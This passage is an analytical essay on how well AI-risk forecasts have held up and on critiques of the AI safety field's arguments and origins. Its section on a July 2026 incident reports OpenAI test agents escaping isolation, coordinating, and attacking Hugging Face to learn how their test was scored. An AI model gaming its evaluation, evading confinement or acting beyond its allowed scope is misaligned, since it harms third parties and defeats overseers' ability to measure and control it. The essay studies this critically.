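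Yudkowsky predicted the Olympiad result better than both groups. In late 2021 he and Paul Christiano discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025. Christiano settled on 8%, and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky's score is 0.71 or better, against 0.85 for Christiano and 0.95 for the superforecasters. All of these are bad scores, and one question proves little, but Garfinkel's list of failures could not include this result because he wrote it in 2022.

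In 2026 the institute concluded from recent test results that the median expert was probably still substantially underestimating AI progress.

### AI 2027

Some of the early thinkers' successors have tried to make forecasts that are easier to check. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two others published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. It included many numerical predictions, and in early 2026 the group graded the ones for 2025.

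AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. That figure is an average over categories of predictions. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, partly because seven of them were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule.

OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion that AI 2027 predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. AI 2027 also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% at the time of publication to 85% by mid-2025, but it only reached 74.5%. The leading companies were at most about two months apart, compared with three to nine months in the scenario.

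At 65% of the pace, the story's rise to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. AI Futures Project moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expects spending on computers and staff to grow more slowly. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had since moved their dates slightly earlier.

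The group deserves credit for publishing figures that could embarrass it. But it graded its own predictions, and those for 2025 were its least daring. It is too early to check its boldest claim, that AI will soon do AI research by itself and speed up everything after that.

People in this community have also made predictions that were too cautious. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy gave a median estimate of about 2050 for when training a transformative AI would become affordable. According to Alexander's later review of her report, quoted by a commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she came close on spending and chip prices but assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the true rate was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows about 4-fold at the first rate and about 240-fold at the second.

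### The attack on Hugging Face

Nearly all these forecasts are about how fast AI would advance. The early thinkers also predicted that AI systems would misbehave in particular ways, and that this would end in catastrophe. Being right about speed would not make them right about these other predictions.

The best recent evidence on AI misbehaviour comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they found a way to exchange messages, and more than half of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

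The agents' behavior fits Norbert Wiener's and Stuart Russell's warnings about machines with badly chosen goals, because the agents sought information about the score when the people running the test wanted an honest measurement. It also fits Steve Omohundro's argument about seeking resources, since access and information are useful for almost any goal. It supports Vernor Vinge's doubt that people could keep a capable machine confined.

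But OpenAI had asked these agents to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face, so the incident is not evidence that an AI given a harmless task would do the same. It also doesn't test I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, because the agents did not redesign themselves, or Nick Bostrom's fear that a machine would hide its intentions until it was too strong to stop. These agents misbehaved while people could still stop them, which is closer to Yann LeCun's expectation that engineers will learn from the failures of weak systems. But LeCun's view depends on engineers noticing such failures in time, and Hugging Face noticed this one before OpenAI did.

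The early thinkers gave no date or probability for an event like this, so their predictions can't be given a Brier score. The people on the mailing lists correctly predicted the kind of failure, but Wiener had done so long before them.

### Catastrophe

The prediction of catastrophe remains unresolved, and success with the other predictions transfers to it only in part. For a given forecaster,

chance of extinction from AI = chance that someone builds a powerful enough AI × chance that it then kills everyone.

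Fast progress raises the first factor, the probability that powerful AI is coming. Suppose a superforecaster put that probability at 50% and reached an overall estimate of 0.38%. If she became certain that powerful AI was coming, her estimate would only double, to 0.76%. It would rise to the experts' 3% only if she had started with a probability of about 13%. Most of the disagreement may therefore be about what a powerful AI would do, and test scores contain little information about that.

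The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether tournament participants' accuracy on questions with known answers correlated with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were close to zero, so the best short-term forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the worst.

Even humanity's survival to 2100 may not show whether superforecasters or experts gave the more reasonable estimate. The squared error would be about 0.00001 for an estimate of 0.38% and about 0.0009 for one of 3%, a difference far too small to favor either. A forecast of 99% would have a squared error of 0.98. Survival would therefore count heavily against Yudkowsky's near-certainty, unless governments had stopped anyone from building a superintelligence, because his forecast would then be untested.

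## How have critics judged the field's credibility, and do its origins count against it?

Nobody can yet check the forecast of an AI catastrophe, so critics have judged the arguments for it and the people who make them. Some of the most careful early criticism came from people who knew the Singularity Institute well and shared its interest in superintelligence.

### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

In 2010 Ben Goertzel, an adviser to the institute and its former director of research, described his latest AGI project on his blog. Readers who followed the institute's ideas told him that he might kill everyone, and one compared going ahead without certainty about safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel answered in an essay that the technology think tank IEET also published. He used the name "Scary Idea" for the view behind these messages, the view that anyone who builds advanced AI without something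 close to a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race.

Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Eliezer Yudkowsky had written on the subject but found no clear argument for this, so he put one together from four premises.

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon lose them.
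3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a sudden intelligence explosion is fairly likely, and people could do little to stop it.
4. Unless the machine started from a provably friendly design, the explosion would probably produce one that does not respect people's right to exist.

He found only the first premise plausible, and it matters less than it seems because engineers do not pick minds at random. He thought human values were robust, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He accepted that an intelligence explosion was possible, but only after a machine had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected the path to that level to be gradual. He thought nobody could estimate the odds for the fourth premise without experimenting on early AGI systems.

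Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. He argued that a proof applies to a mathematical model, while a real machine obeys physical laws that people understand imperfectly, and that "friendliness" is too vague to write into a theorem. He wanted researchers to build "artificial toddlers" and robot helpers and study their behavior before deciding whether to continue. He acknowledged that anyone who accepts the Scary Idea will think these experiments too dangerous to start. He also had an AGI project to defend. But developers have since learned about AI much as he proposed, by building and testing systems, though under more commercial pressure than he had in mind.

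### Karnofsky's review

GiveWell had received repeated requests to evaluate the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend donating to it.

Karnofsky thought that even an AGI designed to be friendly would be extremely dangerous. If the institute wrote down a goal it believed was safe and 100 brilliant people checked the proof, he would still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because everything would depend on an untested theory. He quoted Wei Dai, who had pointed out that cryptographers still find mistakes in security proofs, or in the definition of security itself, after decades of practice.

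Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Both use data to calculate which action would maximise some quantity. A tool then displays that action to the user, as Google Maps displays a route, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky argued that nearly all software works as a tool, that AGI probably could too, and that a tool has no reason to deceive anyone. He thought that by assuming AGI would be an agent, the institute was encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind.

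He also thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant to real AI. He compared some of its work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

Karnofsky also doubted the organisation itself. It had few impressive endorsements and claimed unusual insight into rationality without achievements to match. The 2009 theft had cost it more than a fifth of that year's budget. Some supporters told him that even a tiny chance of saving humanity justified a donation. He rejected this argument and noted that Yudkowsky did too.

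Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered. Yudkowsky defended the institute on tools and agents. He argued that a program that explains its plans to people needs a model of those people and a standard for a good explanation, and that either could go wrong in the same ways as an agent's goals. If the program recommended a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people might be unable to check the answer. He added that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good had not proposed tool AI either, so the institute had hardly neglected an obvious idea.

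Early chatbots were close to Karnofsky's tools, since they only produced text for someone to read. Companies then built agents because customers wanted programs that could finish a job. Karnofsky had considered that people might choose agents in a race for power. He thought the remedy would be to stop reckless developers, who would be unlikely to use a theory of friendliness even if they had one.

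### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Four years later, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he now advocated work on AI risk. He explained his reasons more fully in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

In 2012 he assumed that any important subject has experts. The experts on AI did not endorse the institute, so he inferred that they had strong counterarguments they were not bothering to publish. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and got to know people working on machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have specific reasons for dismissing the risk.

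Karnofsky was most surprised by the reception of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book, but Stuart Russell agreed with its central concern, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. None of the AI researchers he read used his own argument about tools. Reports from the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico persuaded him that there were no better, unpublished counterarguments. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. He had also learned that deep learning makes it hard to see how a program reaches its answers, and that reinforcement learning may make agents easier to build than tools.

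Reading history also changed his view of abstract reasoning. He became less sure that people rarely achieve much without trial and error. Jeremy Bentham, for example, reasoned from simple principles to positions such as equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexuality, long before most people accepted them.

These are better reasons for dropping an objection than for accepting the institute's conclusions. Experts' silence on a question they have not thought about is not evidence for either side. Karnofsky also decided to give more weight to arguments that effective altruists found interesting. He had come to know and like this group, so he was relying partly on people who shared his assumptions. He admitted that his new views might be as flawed as his old ones.

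### Open Philanthropy examines the mathematics

Karnofsky became interested in AI risk but still did not admire MIRI's research. Before making its first grant to MIRI in 2016, Open Philanthropy asked for five of the institute's best recent results, most of which concerned how a program should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has no time to prove. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, reviewed the results, as did seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

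Overall the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though one praised a paper on computer-checked proofs. The five results together seemed to the advisers like what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

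One outside reviewer wrote that MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities". Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that they deliberately chose questions that did not suit existing fields, because other people would neglect those questions.

He also explained that two of the papers were interesting mainly in combination. In one, a program's probabilities respect logic, so if two claims cannot both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1. In the other, a program learns from patterns. After seeing many digits of π, for example, it should consider a distant digit as likely to be a 5 as a 3. Simple methods for the two aims conflicted, and trying to reconcile them led to a more general result called logical induction.

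The disagreement was about more than the quality of the papers. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* says that MIRI was pessimistic about making advanced AI safe unless someone found methods with a better theoretical basis than present-day machine learning. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. That may have been true, but the prediction cannot count in MIRI's favour because it was the same in both cases.

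Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $3 million over two years it had considered. It thought it might have misjudged the research, wanted a variety of approaches in the field, and wanted to recognise MIRI's early work describing the alignment problem. It also complained that the way MIRI communicated had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem.

The following year, Open Philanthropy made its much larger grant after an outstanding machine-learning researcher wrote a very positive review of logical induction. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance. One reviewer could make so much difference because few people were qualified to judge the work.

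Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy therefore came to think that the field's main problem was important and that its best-known institute had done little to solve it.

### Three scholarly objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that defenders of the idea of an intelligence explosion have not given enough evidence for the growth it assumes.

An online *Summary* of his paper outlines two of his reasons. One is that good ideas become harder to find, and even a small decline in the productivity of research adds up over many rounds of self-improvement. The other is that a process can go only as fast as its slowest part. Computer engineers have a formula for this. If machines do a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

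1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If AI did 90% of AI research a thousand times faster, but the rest, such as building chips, took as long as before, research as a whole would go only about ten times faster.

Computer chips are the standard example of ideas becoming harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that keeping chip density growing at its usual rate takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density doubled roughly 20 times over that period, so each doubling took about 15% more work than the one before.

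But this figure also suggests a reply to Thorstad. In the simple version of Good's argument, the doublings speed up unless each takes more than twice as much work as the last. The 15% increase is far below that limit. Chip density is a crude stand-in for intelligence, but diminishing returns alone do not rule out an explosion. The point about slow parts is harder to answer, because a factory does not speed up when its designers think faster. Still, if research went ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year, and Norbert Wiener's warning did not depend on an explosion.

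Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at Oxford and Cambridge institutes devoted to existential risk when they released "Democratising Risk", a critique of the field, in 2021. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) relays much of their criticism, including their objection to Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers a failure to reach "technological maturity". By that definition, a fair and sustainable society that stopped developing new technology would count as a catastrophe. Whether it would be one depends on people's values, and most scholars in the field are white men from rich Western countries. Cremer and Kemp concluded that a small, unrepresentative group was building its own values into what looked like a neutral study of risk.

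Critics also worried about the remedies. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom imagined a world where everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officials can act at once against anyone who seems to be preparing mass murder. He said a civilisation might need this if almost anyone could destroy a city, but they feared it would give ideas to authoritarian governments.

People can fear extinction without sharing Bostrom's values. Scott Alexander argued in 2022 that the danger to people now alive is reason enough to care. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. This is a good reply to the objection about values, but it doesn't address another of Cremer and Kemp's points, that such calculations mean little when nobody knows the probabilities. If the chance is 0.001%, expected deaths fall to 80,000.

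Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, presented a paper at a 2025 conference on computing and the arts, and it appeared as a preprint in February 2026. He argues that without a precise definition of intelligence, nobody can measure how close machines are to AGI. AGI's arrival would also be unique, so forecasters have no earlier cases to check their estimates against. He concludes that speculation about AGI cannot be a legitimate basis for policy.

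This is a good argument against precise probabilities, but also against confident reassurance. If nobody can estimate a danger, nobody can know it is negligible, and governments still have to decide what to allow.

Grba is less convincing when he describes his opponents. He groups Bostrom with people who think intelligent machines will want to dominate because evolution made humans that way. Bostrom instead argues, as Steve Omohundro did, that machines might seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

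### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published their case for a general audience. They argue that engineers grow modern AI through training and do not design its goals. They point out that evolution selected humans for having descendants, yet people invented contraception. Training might likewise produce a machine that behaves well at first but pursues quite different goals once it has more options. They argue that if the machine is much more intelligent than people, it will win any conflict, and humanity will have no second attempt. They want an international ban on building superintelligence.

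Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, called most of the book the best available explanation of the risk for general readers. But he did not accept its thesis, because he thought the book left out crucial counterarguments. He also disliked the final part, on what to do.

The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, was more critical. He objected that developers have far more control than evolution did, since they can test a model in many situations and retrain it. He also criticized the book for treating imperfect goals as if they were catastrophic. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, complained that the book relies on a sudden leap in ability without properly arguing for one.

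Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that even gradual progress must at some point produce the first machine able to defeat humanity, and that every earlier test will have involved machines unable to do so. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on testing, but it does not show that the first such machine would have lethal goals.

Adam Becker, a science writer from outside these circles with a doctorate in astrophysics, reviewed the book for *The Atlantic*. He thought it failed to show that superintelligence was a realistic prospect, and that talk of doom helped the industry by making its products seem more powerful. The second criticism could be correct even if the danger were real, because it is about the book's effects rather than its argument.

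### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres set out the best-known argument from the field's origins in *First Monday* in 2024. Gebru had helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, and Torres is a former longtermist. Their acronym stands for

- transhumanism, extropianism and singularitarianism, which look forward to technology that transforms humanity;
- cosmism, in a modern version that Goertzel promoted, which adds the settlement of space and the merging of minds with machines;
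- rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

Gebru and Torres argue that these seven ideologies form a single bundle descended from early twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. In their view, the bundle's adherents drive the race to AGI and expect it to bring a utopia that would mostly benefit people like themselves. They also make an engineering argument that does not depend on this history, which is that builders can test a system with a defined purpose but have no specification against which to test a machine meant to do everything.

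Some of the links are well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Goertzel and Robin Hanson all took part in the Extropians' discussions. Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn funded several of the organisations. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) began a debate about AGI by listing points of agreement, including that technology can prevent involuntary death and that people can merge with machines.

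There is also evidence of racism. As a student in 1996, Bostrom wrote on the Extropians list that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023 and repudiated the message, though Grba and others object that he did not clearly withdraw the claim about intelligence. His 2002 list of possible threats to humanity included "dysgenic" trends, in which less intelligent people have more children than others, though he added that these would be too slow to matter.

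Motives are much harder to establish than the links, which do not show that companies are building AGI because they want to breed better humans. The Dartmouth researchers had the goal of AGI in 1955, decades before the Extropians, and Demis Hassabis came to it through games and neuroscience. Transhumanists usually want individuals to choose their own enhancements, whereas eugenicists often relied on the state to sterilise people. Gebru and Torres reply that private choices in an unequal society can lead to similar results, which is a reason to worry about enhancement but not evidence of anyone's motives.

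Another common objection is that the label groups together people who disagree. Goertzel named Hanson, Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil among those who rejected the Scary Idea. Goertzel (2015) describes Bostrom as wanting, in *Superintelligence*, heavy regulation of AI and perhaps a small set of approved researchers, while Goertzel himself develops AI in the open. Even shared funders are weak evidence of shared beliefs, since Karnofsky had watched Thiel and Kurzweil speak and thought that both disagreed with the institute they supported.

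This objection does not refute the whole thesis, because people can argue fiercely and still share assumptions. But the label covers both Kurzweil, who welcomes superintelligence, and Yudkowsky, who wants to ban it, so it is little help in predicting what any member will do.

### A conspiracy theory?

In October 2025, Will Douglas Heaven argued in *MIT Technology Review* that belief in AGI is a lot like a conspiracy theory and may be the most consequential one of our time. He pointed to similarities such as a vague central idea that survives failed predictions, the promise of a better world, and believers who feel they see a truth hidden from others. He conceded the comparison was imperfect.

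Part of Heaven's argument is easy to document. Companies define AGI in different ways, enthusiasts have changed their predictions of when it will arrive, and investors have spent enormous sums partly because of the idea. His explanation for why people keep believing is an inference about psychology. He may be right about some of them, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio changed their predictions after seeing what new models could do.

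The comparison with conspiracy theories also leaves out their defining claim, that powerful people are secretly working together. AGI companies announce their goal publicly and compete with each other. Belief in AGI more closely resembles religious prophecies or investment manias, which can also survive failed predictions. Some believers publish forecasts with dates and numbers, then report how badly those forecasts did, which conspiracy theorists seldom do.

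### When an idea's origin matters

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained their experiments. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers use every day without sharing his views on breeding.

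Origin does matter when people rely on someone's word instead of checking the argument themselves. The weight a group's belief deserves depends on how much more likely the group would be to hold it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a disaster, then learns that a certain community predicts one. If the community would predict it with 90% probability when the danger is real and 80% when it isn't, the reader's estimate should rise only to about 11%. If the second figure were 10% instead of 80%, the estimate should rise to 50%.

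Showing that the community would have believed the claim anyway therefore brings the reader's estimate back to 10%, not to zero, because discrediting the support for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false.

A group's support for a belief can be less informative if the group attracts only people who already lean towards that belief, if its members share the same mistakes or profit from the belief, or if nobody outside the group checks their work. These tests apply equally to people who dismiss the danger from AI.

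| Test | Warnings about AI | Promises about AI | Dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of believers | Blogs and career advisers drew in people who found the argument convincing | AGI companies attract people who want to build it | Critics of technology companies may distrust anything that makes the products look powerful |
| Shared errors | Many people learned the argument from Yudkowsky or Bostrom | Companies extend the same trends in computing power | Critics often repeat each other, as Grba repeats Torres on racism |
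| Financial interest | Salaries and grants, and perhaps rules that hurt competitors | Investment, sales and share prices | Investors and companies that want fewer rules; book sales for some authors |
| Lack of outside checking | Much work appears on forums, though Open Philanthropy paid for outside reviews | Customers can test products, but not promises about future ones | Journals review some critiques, though reviewers may share their authors' outlook |

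Financial interest casts more doubt on promises about AI than on warnings, because a company can raise billions of dollars on a claim that nobody can check for years. Selection and shared errors are a greater problem among people who warn about AI, since so many of them learned the subject from the same few writers. Cremer has also said that some senior scholars urged her and Kemp not to publish their criticism, partly for fear of losing funding. If so, outsiders may have seen less disagreement than there was.

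Academic critics usually have less money at stake. But they seldom attach a date or probability to their view that the danger is imaginary, so nobody can check their accuracy either. They can also repeat the mistakes of earlier critics who misread the people they were attacking.

These tests matter for claims about the probability of extinction, because most people who hold a view on it have had to rely partly on somebody else's judgement. Readers don't need the tests for an argument they can check for themselves, such as Russell's example of the coffee robot, which would work equally well if a company's marketing department had written it.

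### Rocketry and its outsiders

The early history of rocketry shows that an idea with strange origins can be right. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a provincial Russian schoolteacher, published a theory of space travel in 1903. As a teenager he had studied in a Moscow library where Nikolai Fyodorov worked. Fyodorov, the founder of Russian cosmism, wanted science to resurrect the dead and settle them in space. In the 1930s Jack Parsons, a self-taught chemist and later a devoted occultist, helped start the group that grew into NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

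Respectable opinion has sometimes been badly wrong about speculative thinkers. In 1920 *The New York Times* mocked the physicist Robert Goddard for thinking that a rocket could work in a vacuum. Goddard was right, and the newspaper published a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon.

The comparison with rocketry cannot prove that the early AI thinkers are right. People remember rocketry because it succeeded, while other visions with equally odd founders failed or, like Eric Drexler's assemblers, have not yet been built. A fair test would need a list of all such fields, made before anyone knew which would succeed.

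The rocket pioneers also had something that the people who warn about AI still lack. Tsiolkovsky's equation for a rocket in empty space is

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel / mass without fuel).

A rocket with an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second must weigh about 20 times as much with fuel as without it to gain 9 kilometres per second, so fuel must be 95% of its starting weight. Any physicist could check this, whatever they thought of Fyodorov, and Goddard tested a small rocket in a field in 1926. No comparable equation gives the chance that a superintelligence would turn against people, and nobody knows how well experiments on weaker machines apply to stronger ones.

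Rocket enthusiasts were also better at predicting that rockets would work than at predicting how people would use them. Members of a German society for space travel dreamed of flights to other planets, but the army hired one of them, Wernher von Braun, and used his rockets to bomb London and Antwerp. The rocket pioneers therefore resemble Goertzel and Shane Legg, who predicted that people could build AGI, more than they resemble those who predict what AGI would do to humanity.
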